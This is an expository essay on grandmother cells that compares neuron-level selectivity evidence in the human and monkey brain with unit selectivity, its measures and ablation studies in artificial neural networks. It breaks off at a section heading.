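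The recordings are strong evidence of invariance but much weaker evidence of selectivity. Quian Quiroga and colleagues denied having found neurons that each code for one thing, and they gave three reasons. Some cells responded to more than one person, a half-hour session could test only a tiny part of what a patient knows, and the researchers had so quickly found pictures that made neurons fire. According to Scientific American, the day after they found the Aniston neuron, they showed the patient more pictures related to Aniston, and the neuron also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. A neuron that responded to Luke Skywalker also responded to Yoda.

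### Why the search succeeded too often

Suppose a patient knows 10,000 things and each cell responds to exactly one of them. If an experimenter shows pictures of 100 of those things, only 1% of the cells will respond to any of the pictures. The percentage is the same whether each thing has one cell or, as in Lettvin's story, 18,000, because each extra cell also responds to only one thing in 10,000. It would be higher only if the experimenter happened to pick things that have more cells than average.

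In *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (2006), Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues analysed 34 sessions with 11 patients. An average session had 42 recordings and 88 pictures. If every cell responded to one thing in 10,000, an average session would have 0.37 responsive recordings. They found 7.9, 21 times as many. Thorpe, who is sympathetic to grandmother cells, concedes that the hit rate "seems too high".

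To turn this into an estimate, Waydo and colleagues define the sparseness *a* as the fraction of all stimuli that a cell responds to. They begin by treating every value of *a* from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and then use Bayes' rule to update on the data. If a cell responds to k out of S pictures, the probability of each value of *a* becomes proportional to

aᵏ(1 − a)ˢ⁻ᵏ

For a cell that responds to one picture in 100, the most likely sparseness is 1%, but the average over all possible values, weighted by their probability, is about 2%. A cell that responds to none could still have a sparseness of 1% or more. Since one cell provides so little information, the researchers extended the method to combine all the cells in a session, including those that never responded, and averaged the results over 1,425 recordings.

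With the threshold of five standard deviations, the average was 0.54% and the most likely value was 0.23%. A looser threshold of three standard deviations raised these to 1.2% and 0.70%. They concluded that *a* probably lies between 0.2% and 1%.

The often-quoted figure of 50 to 150 things per neuron also depends on how many things a person can recognise. Waydo and colleagues assume 10,000 to 30,000, and 0.54% of that is 54 to 162. Each thing would then activate 0.54% of about a billion neurons, or around five million. With the most likely value of 0.23%, each neuron would respond to 23 to 69 things and each thing would activate a little over two million neurons. The figure of "a million or so" neurons in Scientific American is lower than both of these estimates.

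Some biases make the estimate too high. An electrode detects only neurons that fire during the session. In one part of the rat hippocampus, 120 to 140 neurons lie within range of a standard four-wire electrode, but researchers usually identify only one to five. The pictures also showed things the patients knew well, which may activate more cells than less familiar things. Waydo and colleagues therefore call their result an upper bound. A smaller bias makes the estimate too low, because some of the unresponsive cells may have nothing to do with representing objects. Leaving out half of the unresponsive cells raises the average from 0.54% to 0.9%.

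They also consider that these cells might signal which things are recent or familiar, rather than what they are. Such a memory system might keep track of only a few hundred things at a time. If it tracked 200, a sparseness of 0.54% would mean that each cell responds to about one thing. The recordings constrain this percentage much better than they constrain the total number of things it applies to.

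According to Plaut and McClelland, Bowers replied that the 50 to 150 stimuli might all be of the same person. This reply fails because the calculation multiplies a fraction by a number of distinct things, so its result is also a number of distinct things. Plaut and McClelland add that if each cell stood for one thing and responded to 0.2% of everything, a person could know only 500 things.

A better reply is that the things a cell responds to tend to be closely related. Quian Quiroga and his colleagues make this point in *Scientific American*, adding that someone could describe the Aniston neuron as a grandmother cell for the two blonde women in *Friends*. They consider this a question of semantics. The description would be stronger evidence if someone had proposed it before the cell was tested with pictures of Kudrow. There is also reason to expect cells that respond to less closely related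 things. Quian Quiroga and his colleagues compare their cells to place cells, neurons in the rodent hippocampus that fire only when the animal is in one particular spot. But Plaut and McClelland point out that the same place cell can fire in a completely different spot in a second, very similar enclosure. An experimenter who used only the first enclosure would have thought the cell had one meaning.

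### One population of cells or two?

The weakest assumption in the estimate is that all cells have the same sparseness. If all of them responded to 0.54% of stimuli, an average session should have had 15.9 responsive recordings, with responses to 17.9 pictures in total. The real sessions averaged 7.9 responsive recordings, with responses to 16.4 pictures. About half as many cells as predicted responded to nearly as many pictures as predicted, as would be expected if a few cells respond to several pictures each and most respond to hardly any. Waydo and colleagues nevertheless think their model agrees very well with the data.

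Magyar and Collins tested this on later recordings, also from the human medial temporal lobe, that used around 100 pictures. The model that gave all cells the same sparseness fitted extremely badly. For the hippocampus, a model with two populations fitted well, with 7% of the cells responding to 2.6% of stimuli and the other 93% to only about 0.1%. The two-population model fitted less well in the other three regions, especially the parahippocampal cortex.

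If 1,000 hippocampal neurons were tested with 100 pictures, 70 would belong to the small population, and about 65 of those would respond to at least one picture. The other 930 would belong to the large population, and about 89 of those would respond to at least one. About 56 neurons would respond to two or more pictures, 52 of them from the small population. The cells that most clearly respond to several things are therefore not representative of the rest.

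This weakens the sampling argument but doesn't reverse it, since 0.1% of 10,000 to 30,000 things is still 10 to 30 things per cell. Collins and Jin, who had inferred two populations from the earlier data, also count the cells that electrodes miss, which may outnumber the reported cells by 30 to one. If the missed cells all belong to the large population, the same responses are spread over far more cells, and each would respond to about one thing in 30,000 instead of 0.1%. They calculate that the large population could distinguish 100,000 categories or more, with each cell representing only one.

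Whether the data support grandmother cells depends on why the missed cells are silent. They may respond only to pictures the patients weren't shown, as the theory requires, or they may do something else entirely. Waydo and colleagues note that the reason is unclear, so the data are consistent with grandmother cells but aren't evidence for them. A direct measurement on one such neuron would take thousands of conceptually different stimuli, according to Magyar and Collins, but the patients had only about 30 minutes per session.

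Quian Quiroga and Kreiman (2010), in *Measuring sparseness in the brain*, respond to Bowers by arguing that local, distributed and grandmother-cell codes lie on a continuum and are hard to tell apart in real data, so researchers should measure sparseness rather than sort codes into categories. They also expect the code to vary across the brain, with distributed codes in the first sensory areas and sparser, more invariant ones higher up. Measuring sparseness is sensible, but an average can be as misleading as a category. The average over Magyar and Collins's two hippocampal populations is about 0.28%, which describes neither population. Sparseness also doesn't show whether the things that activate a cell are related.

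### Faces as positions along axes

In 2017, Le Chang and Doris Tsao published what many took to be the end of grandmother cells in visual cortex. They described faces as points in a space with 50 dimensions, so that 50 numbers specify each face. As Bowers summarises their results, cells in the monkey's inferior temporal cortex responded to position along single axes of this space, and the pattern over about 200 such cells identified the face. In its simplest form, the response of such a cell is

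r = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅₀x₅₀

where the x's describe the face, the w's define the cell's axis and b is a constant. Two faces at the same position along the axis produce the same response, however much they differ in other ways. The cell has no favourite face either, because a face further along the axis would excite it more. But in any small set of faces, one will be the furthest along. An experimenter who showed 27 faces could easily mistake such a cell for one that stands for an individual.

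Chang and Tsao found no cells that stood for individual faces. Quian Quiroga wrote in the same issue of the journal that this might end the long dispute over grandmother cells in visual cortex.

Bowers replied that they had run the wrong experiment. The monkeys saw human faces they didn't know, and no version of the theory predicts that a monkey has a cell for a human stranger. He added that Quian Quiroga and colleagues had deliberately used familiar people in their search for selective cells in humans. In *Researchers Keep Rejecting Grandmother Cells after Running the Wrong Experiments*, Bowers, Martin and Gale (2019) extend the complaint to the whole field, saying that the main evidence against grandmother cells consists of failures to find cells for unfamiliar things.

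Bowers is right that the result doesn't refute his theory. A monkey could have cells that represent every face along such axes, and further cells, fed by them, that represent the individuals it knows. However, Chang and Tsao's result doesn't show that these grandmother cells exist, so localists still have to find them.

Booth and Rolls (1998) familiarized macaques with ten plastic objects by putting them in the animals' home cages, then recorded from the temporal visual cortex while showing four views of each object. Most of the neurons that responded to visual stimuli responded to only some views of some objects. A small subset responded to all views of one or more objects. This is the invariance that the grandmother cell theory requires, but ten objects are too few to test selectivity.

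### From selectivity to causal role

None of these experiments switched a cell off or on, so they can't directly show what the cells do, but the location of the human cells provides a clue. They are in the hippocampus and neighbouring tissue, a region that a surgeon removed from both sides of the brain of a patient known as H.M. in 1953. According to Scientific American, H.M. could still recognise the people and objects he had known before but could no longer form new lasting memories. If recognition survives the loss of the whole region, it can't depend on individual cells there. Plaut and McClelland therefore say that the Aniston neuron has no direct bearing on Bowers's hypothesis, which is about how people recognise things by sight.

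Quian Quiroga and his co-authors write in Scientific American that they think these cells help to form memories, which offers another explanation for why the Jennifer Aniston cell also responded to Lisa Kudrow. They suggest that when two concepts become associated, some cells that responded to one begin to respond to both, and that this overlap may be how the brain stores the association. On that view, a cell needs to respond to more than one concept to help store the link between them. H.M.'s case supports a role for the region in memory, but it doesn't show that the overlap stores associations.

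Roy describes an experiment by Cerf and colleagues that comes closer to giving single cells a function. The researchers picked four neurons in each patient that responded to four different pictures. They then superimposed two of the pictures and asked the patient to bring out one of them by thinking about it. A computer adjusted the mixture every tenth of a second according to how fast the neurons were firing. Patients made the target fully visible in 596 of 864 trials, while the wrong picture became fully visible in 202 and time ran out in the other 66. So thinking about something, with the help of a faint picture of it, can activate a cell selective for it. But the cells affected the screen only because the researchers had connected them to it, and the experiment doesn't show what the rest of the brain does with their signals.

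When Thomas, Van Hulle and Vogels analysed the recordings from monkeys that sorted trees from non-trees, their program did just as well without the category-specific neurons. Thomas and French attribute this to how rarely those neurons fired. The category-specific neurons had an average sparseness of 0.15, against 0.37 for all the recorded neurons, so together they probably covered too few of the trees. The more broadly tuned neurons only fired more for one category than the other, but many such neurons can be accurate together. If 49 independent neurons each point to the right answer 60% of the time, a majority vote among them is right about 92% of the time. A brain therefore wouldn't need selective cells for this task, though the program can't show which cells the monkeys' brains used.

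The same difficulty applies to population codes. Bowers cites a commentary by Rossion and Taubert, who reject grandmother cells but also doubt Chang and Tsao's conclusion. They point out that a program may identify faces from the activity of a group of cells even if those cells are unimportant for recognising faces.

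## How selective are single units in artificial networks?

An experimenter can record how every unit in an artificial network responds to every picture in the training set. In a brain, electrodes miss some cells, and a recording session may last only half an hour. Researchers still disagree about how selective artificial units are, mainly because they measure selectivity in different ways.

### The units that revived the idea

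Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, asked whether a network could develop "grandmother neurons" from unlabeled pictures. They trained a network to turn frames from 10 million YouTube videos, one per video, into a sparse code and reconstruct them from it. A threshold on the best unit's activation separated faces from other things in 37,000 test pictures with 81.7% accuracy. Answering "no face" every time would have scored 64.8%, and the best of 100,000 simple filters scored 74%.

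The unit kept responding when a face changed size or turned to the side, but it misclassified about 6,800 pictures. Its performance depended on experience with faces. When the researchers removed the frames that contained faces and retrained the network, the best unit reached only 72.5% accuracy. The original network also had units that responded to human bodies and cat faces, and the "cat unit" became famous after the work was presented at a conference in 2012.

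In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) trained a network to recognise 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries, and looked for units that respond to objects. For each unit, they collected the 60 pictures that activated it most and cut out the regions that activated it. Online workers named what the regions had in common and marked any that didn't fit. The unit's *precision* was the share of regions that fit, and Zhou and colleagues concentrated on units with precision above 75%.

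They counted 141 object detectors among the 256 units in the last convolutional layer, although nobody had labelled any objects for the network. Several units often detected the same kind of object, such as buildings (15 units) and lamps (six). Each lamp unit detected a particular type of lamp, so unlike Lettvin's mother cells, these units were not interchangeable copies. The number of units for an object correlated more strongly with how useful the object was for telling scenes apart (0.84) than with how common it was (0.54).

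CLIP, a vision system that OpenAI trained to match pictures with text, has a unit with much more invariance. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes the unit as responding to photographs of spiders and of Spider-Man in costume, to comics and spider-themed icons, and to the written word "spider". OpenAI's announcement, *multimodal neurons*, compares it to the human neuron that responded to Halle Berry's face, her costume and her name.

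The Spider-Man unit also responds to spiders, so it is less selective than a grandmother cell should be. Goh and colleagues found no unit for Jennifer Aniston alone. A unit for *Friends* responds to her, much as the patient's neuron also turned out to respond to her co-star. They also noticed that some units behave quite differently at medium and strong activations, so the pictures that activate a unit most strongly may be a poor guide to what else it responds to.

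### How many filters does a cat need?

Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014), in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, had already objected to judging units by the pictures that activate them most strongly. If a filter's top ten pictures are all cats, its response to other cats is still unknown. In a section titled "Are there grandmother cells in CNNs?" (convolutional neural networks), they set a stricter standard. A grandmother cell for cats has to respond strongly to all cats (high recall) and to nothing else (high precision).

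They applied this standard to the 256 filters in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that started the current wave of neural network research. For each of 20 object classes, they ranked the filters by average precision, which is roughly the precision averaged over all levels of recall. Only a few classes, such as bicycles, people, cars and cats, had a filter that resembled a grandmother cell. For most classes, precision dropped sharply even at modest recall. The result for people may overstate the filter's selectivity, because people are the most common class in this collection and even a random filter gets a higher average precision for a common class.

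Next they measured how many filters each class needs. They trained a simple classifier on the responses of all 256 filters, ranked the filters by their weights in it, and trained new classifiers on only the top one, two, three, five and so on. The median class needed 40 filters to reach 90% of the performance with all 256. The number was 15 for people, 20 for cats, and 100 for cows and sofas. Reaching half of the full performance took one filter for people, two each for cats, dogs and televisions, and 25 for sofas.

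These numbers may be too high, since ranking filters by weight doesn't necessarily find the smallest sufficient set. They also measure how many filters a newly trained classifier needs, and AlexNet's own later layers may use the filters differently. Still, needing 40 filters for a typical class is hard to reconcile with one grandmother cell per class, unless most of the 40 are copies.

Agrawal and colleagues also listed the 50 most useful filters for each class and found little overlap between the lists, which they took as further evidence of a distributed code. This is weak evidence, because little overlap is, if anything, what we'd expect from a local code with many units per class. Also, there are 20 lists of 50 filters but only 256 filters to choose from, so the average filter appears on almost four lists however the network represents objects. The average overlap between two lists therefore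 can't fall below about 15%, and choosing filters at random would produce 19.5%.

Their measurements of sparseness are more informative. About 28% of the activations in this layer were above zero, compared with 16% and 22% in the next two layers. When they replaced every positive activation with 1, a classifier trained on the last of these layers scored 73.7 instead of 74.1, so which units are on matters much more for classification than how strongly they are on. Judged by the share of activations above zero, the code is moderately sparse. It is much less sparse than the code in the human medial temporal lobe, for which Waydo and colleagues estimated 0.2–1%, although they counted only strong responses.

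### Matching units to labelled pixels

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the online workers' judgements with an automatic score. They assembled a collection of pictures with labels for about 1,200 concepts: scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. Most labels say which pixels a concept occupies. For each unit, the method sets a threshold that the activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all pictures, and highlights those positions. The score for a concept is

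overlap = (area both highlighted and labelled) / (area highlighted, labelled or both)

with both areas added up over the pictures. A unit counts as a detector if its overlap with some concept exceeds 0.04, and it takes the name of the concept with the highest overlap.

That threshold is low. If the highlighted and labelled areas are equally large, a score of 0.04 means that less than 8% of each overlaps. But the fixed 0.5% also limits the score. If a concept covers 5% of the pictures' area and a unit highlights 0.5% of it, the score can't exceed 0.10 even if every highlighted pixel is correct. The score therefore depends on both how accurate a unit is and how much space its concept takes up.

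Bau and colleagues used the method to compare units with random mixtures of units. In the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes, they counted how many different concepts had a detector. When they rotated the axes at random, the number fell by 80%, although reversing the rotation before the next layer would leave the network's output unchanged.

The units of this layer are therefore easier to interpret than random combinations of units, contrary to an earlier report that found no difference. But a random mixture of 256 units is a weak comparison, and some other direction could still match a concept better than the best unit does. Good performance also doesn't depend on such units. Adding batch normalisation, a common training technique that rescales activations, raised the network's accuracy from 50.0% to 50.5% but considerably reduced the number of detectors.

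### Four measures of one unit

Bowers, who defends grandmother cells in the brain, helped carry out the most sceptical study of them in artificial networks. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) applied several measures of selectivity to the same units of AlexNet, this time in a version trained to sort pictures into 1,000 classes. They recorded from 233 units in the last convolutional layer (conv5), 2,738 in the next layer (fc6) and 2,239 in the one after that (fc7), using the 721,536 pictures the network classified correctly.

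Their main example is fc6.1199, unit number 1199 in layer fc6, which seems to detect monarch butterflies. The pictures included 1,241 monarchs. The measures give very different impressions of it:

| Measure | Definition | Score of fc6.1199 |
|---|---|---|
| Precision over the top 60 | Members of the class among the 60 pictures that excite the unit most, divided by 60 | 59/60 = 0.98 |
| Class-conditional mean selectivity | (μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂), where μ₁ is the mean activation for the class and μ₂ the mean for all other pictures | 0.92 |
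| Recall at perfect precision | Share of the class that excites the unit more than any picture outside the class does | At most 59/1,241 = 0.05 |
| Informedness | Recall + specificity − 1, at the threshold where this is highest; specificity is the share of other pictures that don't pass the threshold | 0.82 |

Precision over the top 60 is based on only one picture in 12,000. It leaves out the other 1,182 monarchs, including 72 for which the unit's activation is zero even though AlexNet classified them correctly. With the threshold just below the top 60, recall is 5%, so informedness is also only about 0.05.

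Mean selectivity, which Morcos and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses all the pictures, but a unit can score highly simply by being silent most of the time. The average activation of fc6.1199 for monarchs is 39.2. A score of 0.92 then implies an average of about 1.6 for everything else:

39.2 × (1 − 0.92) / (1 + 0.92) ≈ 1.6

But the unit's activation is zero for 83% of the other pictures, so it must average about 9.5 for the rest. If it averaged 9.5 across all the other pictures, the unit's score would be only 0.61.

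Gale and colleagues constructed examples showing how badly this measure can fail. In one, a unit that responds to a single picture of a butterfly and to nothing else gets a perfect score of 1. In another, a unit that responds strongly to everything, but slightly more strongly to every butterfly than to anything else, gets 0.06. The measure has similar problems with real units. Unit fc7.0 scores 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, but the most common class among the pictures that activate it most strongly is orangutans.

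Recall at perfect precision has the opposite fault, because a single picture from another class can sharply lower the score. The 60 pictures that most strongly activate fc6.1199 include one that isn't a monarch, so no more than 59 monarchs can rank above it. Informedness is the only one of the four measures that uses every picture without depending much on a few of them. It also doesn't depend on how common the class is, which matters for the figure that Gale and colleagues emphasise most.

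The measures disagree for other units too. In fc7, 1,487 of the 2,239 units had a mean selectivity above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. Across all units, correlations between precision, mean selectivity, informedness and recall at 95% precision range from 0.09 to 0.38. Readers therefore learn little from a claim that a network has "highly selective units" unless they know which measure was used.

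### What "99% false alarms" means

According to Gale and colleagues, more than 99% of the pictures that excite fc6.1199 above its best threshold are not monarchs. Their counts allow a check. Of the 721,536 pictures, 596,734 leave the unit at zero, so 124,802 excite it at least slightly. Only 1,169 of these are monarchs, and the other 123,633 make up 99.06%. But if any activation above zero counts as a detection, then

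informedness = 1,169/1,241 + 596,662/720,295 − 1 = 0.94 + 0.83 − 1 = 0.77

This unit's published maximum informedness is 0.82, so the best threshold must be higher than zero. Informedness is recall minus the share of other pictures that pass the threshold. Recall there is at most 94.2%, so at most 12.2% of the other pictures, or about 88,000, can pass. With 1,169 monarchs, false alarms are at most 98.7% of the pictures above the threshold. The same calculation gives about 98% for the unit with the highest informedness, 0.91, for which the paper also reports more than 99%.

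These discrepancies are small, but the meaning of the percentage matters. Gale and colleagues define the false-alarm rate as the share of pictures outside the class that pass the threshold, which is at most 12% for fc6.1199. The 99% figure is the share of pictures above the threshold that are not monarchs, and it is so high mostly because monarchs make up only about 0.17% of all the pictures.

Even a far better detector, one that responded to 99% of monarchs and only 1% of other pictures, would look bad by this standard. It would respond to about 1,230 monarchs and 7,200 other pictures, so 85% of the pictures above its threshold would be false alarms. Even if every monarch passed the threshold, monarchs would be in the majority only if fewer than one in 580 of the other pictures passed too.

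Although fc6.1199 has too many false alarms to identify monarchs by itself, an imprecise unit can be very useful in combination with others. The odds that a picture shows a monarch start at about 1 to 580, and they are multiplied by at least 7.7 if fc6.1199 is above its best threshold. Four independent units of this quality, all above threshold for the same picture, would raise the odds to about 6 to 1. Real units in one layer are unlikely to be independent, so the network would need more than four, but fc6 has 4,096 units.

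### The strict test fails output units too

Gale and colleagues call a unit *localist* if every picture in a class excites it more than any picture outside the class does. None of the hidden units they examined (those before the output layer) met this standard. The highest recall at perfect precision was 0.08, for another monarch unit, fc7.255. Some units did meet the standard in small recurrent networks that Bowers and colleagues had trained to remember several words at once.

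However, it is strict enough to exclude units designed to represent a class. In an earlier version of the work, *Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units*, Gale, Blything and colleagues (2019) also tested AlexNet's output units. The units' average recall at perfect precision was only about 5%. The goldfinch unit, one of the best, scored 8.4%, about the same as fc7.255. After the network's final step, which turns the 1,000 outputs into probabilities that add up to one, the goldfinch unit's score rose to 95.2% and the average rose to about 80%.

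The reason is that the network compares different output units on the same picture. It labels a picture "goldfinch" if the goldfinch unit is more active than the other 999 on that picture, even if the goldfinch unit was more active for some other picture. Recall at perfect precision instead compares the same unit's activity across pictures. A low score therefore doesn't show that a unit fails to represent a class. Hidden units do differ from output units on average, though, since the mean score in each hidden layer was below 0.25%.

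Gale and colleagues also tested the units with feature visualisation. They used a generator network to synthesise 100 images that excited each unit as strongly as possible, then showed the sets to 333 people, who said whether the same sort of object, animal or place kept appearing. At least 80% of viewers said yes for 4.3% of the units in conv5 and 3.1% in fc6, compared with 59.3% of output units. Even among these units, the name viewers gave matched the class of the real picture that most excited the unit for only 34% in conv5 and 23% in fc6, compared with 95% in the output layer.

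The figure of under 5% excludes some recognisable features, because participants had to answer no if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture. Separately, a synthesised image may not be a reliable guide to a unit.

### Detecting a part instead of a class

A unit can still be an excellent detector of a part or texture even if it is a poor detector of every object class. Bau and colleagues mention a unit in an image classifier that responds to bicycle wheels. If it were tested as a bicycle detector, unicycles would count as false alarms and a bicycle with hidden wheels would count as a miss. Similarly, each of Zhou and colleagues' six lamp units would have low recall for lamps in general.

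Gale and colleagues partly accept this. They think fc6.1199 responds to unknown features that are more common in monarchs than in other classes. They object only to calling it a monarch detector, and they are right about that. But the absence of units for object classes is not evidence against a local code for simpler features, such as stripes. None of the measures in the table would reveal such a code, because they all use the network's 1,000 class labels.

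The reply needs to specify a definite feature. If fc6.1199 detects, say, a pattern of black veins on orange, then the 72 monarch pictures that produce zero activation should lack that pattern, and the other pictures that activate the unit strongly should contain something like it. Without such a prediction, anyone could defend any unit as selective by describing its feature in a sufficiently complicated way. Network Dissection avoids this problem by fixing its list of concepts in advance, but it can't identify a feature that isn't on the list.

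However, its labels don't always hold up in other pictures. Gale and colleagues tested units that *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer version of the original study, had classified as bus detectors. They used 100,000 pictures, 300 of them from three classes of bus. In GoogLeNet, a later image classifier, the 100 pictures that most strongly activated the unit with the highest overlap score for buses included no buses. For the best unit in another classifier, VGG-16, 53 of the top 100 pictures showed buses, far more than the 0.3 expected by chance but well short of the 75% that Zhou and colleagues required.

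Some of those false alarms may be correct detections. Each picture in this collection has only one label, so a bus in the background of a picture labelled "traffic light" would count as an error. But this is unlikely to explain 100 wrong pictures out of 100. The GoogLeNet unit probably detects something that buses share with other things, and "bus" was the closest concept on the list.

Gale and colleagues suggest that a reasonable standard for an object detector might be that, at some threshold, the unit responds to most of the class and most of what it responds to belongs to the class. The published figures don't show whether fc6.1199 meets this standard. At the threshold that only the top 60 pictures pass, nearly all of them are monarchs, but 95% of monarchs are missed. At the threshold with the highest informedness, at least 82% of monarchs pass, but they make up a tiny minority of the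 pictures that pass. The unit would qualify only if some threshold between these two met both conditions.

### Newer measures

In 2026 researchers extended the search to networks that don't process pictures. Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, examined TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables. Their tables described visits to a hospital emergency department, and the concepts were diagnoses. For each unit and each diagnosis, they calculated the *mutual information*, which is how much the unit's activation reveals about whether the patient has the diagnosis. They then found p, the share of the network's 2,304 units that reveal at least as much, and defined

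surprisal = −log p

selectivity = surprisal for one diagnosis / total surprisal for all diagnoses

A unit that ranked first for one diagnosis and last for all the others would have a selectivity of 1. The highest selectivity was 0.73, for a unit associated with congenital malformations, and the researchers concluded that they had not identified any grandmother cells. They also picked the best combination of unit and diagnosis for each of four prediction tasks, and only two of the four combinations were statistically significant. Because the measure uses ranks, a unit can score highly for a diagnosis that no unit tracks well, as long as it does slightly better than the other units.

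In *ConceptTracer*, Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026) replaced the ranks with the mutual information itself. They repeatedly shuffled the patients' sets of diagnoses and recalculated the scores to see what chance would produce. In a newer version of TabPFN, fewer than 1% of the units were both significantly informative about a particular diagnosis and significantly selective for it.

The leading diagnoses also changed, from congenital malformations and transport accidents in the first study to mental disorders, heart failure and cancers, among others, in the second. The second study used a different network and a different measure, and it left out diagnoses with fewer than 100 cases, so it isn't clear which change was responsible.

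Both versions of selectivity depend on how many concepts are on the list. A unit that is equally informative about everything scores 4.2% with the second study's 24 broad categories of diagnosis, but 0.3% with its 354 narrow ones. Mutual information is also the same whether a unit switches on or off when the diagnosis is present, so a unit that is active except when one particular diagnosis is present could get a perfect score.

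Selectivity also depends on the comparison inputs, and Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, tried to control for this in OpenCoder, a language model for computer code. To find the units that respond to a Python "for" loop, Wilam generated one set of prompts containing such loops and another containing the word "for" in other roles, such as in a comment. A unit's score is the difference between its average activations for the two sets, divided by how much its activation normally varies at that kind of position in ordinary code.

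Wilam also generated all the prompts a second time to see how much the scores changed. In a further check, based on one Oikarinen and colleagues published in 2025, Wilam shuffled the labels of the two sets, which should remove any real effect. The real profile of scores was typically about 11 times as large as the 95th percentile of the shuffled profiles.

For each of 169 elements of Python, Wilam then listed the highest-scoring 5% of the model's 147,456 units. Removing the listed units generally harmed the model's predictions more than removing random ones. But the lists depended on what counted as normal variation. Using coarser definitions of "that kind of position" typically changed 13–27% of the units on a list. For between 78 and 167 of the 169 elements, depending on the definition, this changed the list more than generating new prompts did.

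The lists of units for different uses of a word overlap only partly. "For" can introduce a loop or appear inside a comprehension, a compact way to build a list. The two uses share about a quarter of their units, compared with 5% by chance and 87% when Wilam generated new prompts for the same loop. The units listed for the loop also tend to appear on many other lists. This looks like a distributed code, but because the rule always picks 5% of the units, we can't tell whether a handful of them would have been enough.

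## What happens when a unit is removed or switched on?

Recordings alone can't show whether a network relies on a unit or whether the unit is just active at the same time as the behavior. To find out, an experimenter has to change the unit's activation and see what else changes. The experimenter can also undo the change afterward.

### Ways to interfere with a unit

The experimenter first measures how well the intact network performs on a set of test pictures. The network then processes the same pictures while a line of code overwrites the chosen unit's activation. The later layers compute as usual from the altered value, and any change in performance is due to the intervention.

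The conclusions we can draw from removing a unit or switching it on depend on the activation value we set. Suppose a unit's activation is 10 for the 10% of pictures that contain a bed and 0 for the rest, so its mean is 1.

- *Setting it to zero* removes the signal from the pictures with beds and leaves the others unchanged.
- *Replacing it with the mean* reduces the signal for pictures with beds from 10 to 1, but also adds a faint false signal to every other picture.
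- *Flipping its sign*, for example by multiplying the activation by −3, turns 10 into −30. The later layers lose the evidence for a bed and receive strong evidence against one.
- *Forcing it on* means setting it to 10 or more for a picture without a bed.

Setting a unit to zero or to its mean tests necessity. If performance drops, the network as trained needs the unit for that task. If it doesn't, the unit may be idle, or other units may do the same job. Forcing a unit to be active tests sufficiency, in the strong sense that the unit's activity makes the concept appear. An experimenter can test a weaker kind of sufficiency by removing all the other units in the layer and checking what the network can still do. Flipping the sign of a unit's activity shows that the unit can influence the outcome, but it isn't a clean test of necessity, because it adds a false signal as well as removing a true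 one.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, compared the first two methods and found that replacing units with their means did more harm than setting them to zero. This may be because a unit like the bed unit is usually at zero and never at its mean of 1, so setting a hundred such units to their means at once adds up many small false signals. But for a unit whose activation always lies between 50 and 52, zero would be further from its normal values than the mean.

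### Selective units that seemed not to matter

Morcos and colleagues tested whether the most selective units are also the most important. They used three networks: a small one that reads handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network that sorts small pictures into ten classes, and a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They set one unit at a time to zero and compared the rise in the network's error on test pictures with the unit's class-conditional mean selectivity.

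Removing a more selective unit generally did no more harm than removing a less selective one. In the digit network, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the harm from removing it was 0.095, where 1 would be perfect agreement. In the ten-class network it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Some of that negative correlation may come from pooling the layers, because early-layer units were less selective and removing them did more harm. But even within single layers, the researchers found no sign that more selective units matter more.

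They also found that networks that memorise depend more on individual units. When they shuffled some of the training labels, a network could only memorise those pictures, and its accuracy fell faster as they removed units. Similarly, among 200 networks trained on the same correctly labelled pictures, the five that did best on new pictures withstood the removal of units better than the five that did worst.

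Morcos and colleagues concluded that highly selective units may even be harmful, and that studying such units may mislead researchers who are trying to understand networks. They added that they had measured selectivity for classes, not for features.

### Overall accuracy and accuracy per class

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the experiment but looked at each class separately. In one network, an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place, a unit in the last convolutional layer responded to beds. Removing this unit lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. For more than half of the units in that layer, removing the unit lowered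 accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

Such damage barely changes overall accuracy, which is an average over all classes. If accuracy on youth hostels falls by 23 percentage points, the average over 365 classes falls by 0.06 points. Even if the network got every image of a typical class wrong, overall accuracy would fall by only about 0.14 points.

Looking only at the worst-hit class can overstate a unit's effect, because among 365 classes with 200 test pictures each, a few will lose some correct answers by chance whatever the experimenter removes. Zhou and colleagues therefore also removed random directions. They rotated the layer's axes, set one of the new coordinates to zero, and rotated back. This did less damage to the worst-hit class than removing a unit did, both in AlexNet and in a newer 18-layer network, so chance can't explain the whole effect.

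Their results agree with those of Morcos and colleagues where the two overlap. Removing a more selective unit caused a smaller drop in overall accuracy but a larger drop in accuracy on the worst-hit class. A simple classifier that used a unit's selectivity for each class correctly predicted the worst-hit class for 38% of units in networks it hadn't seen, compared with 0.3% for random guesses. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) similarly describes some units that matter for most classes, some that matter only for particular classes, and some that don't matter at all.

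Averaging explains less about two of the three networks that Morcos and colleagues used, because these had only ten classes. If one unit had been indispensable for recognising the digit 7, the network would have lost about a tenth of its correct answers when that unit was removed, a drop that is hard to miss. Redundancy is a better explanation for these two networks. The digit network had 128 units in each hidden layer, about 13 for every digit, so it could probably spare any one of them.

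### Twenty units for a ski resort

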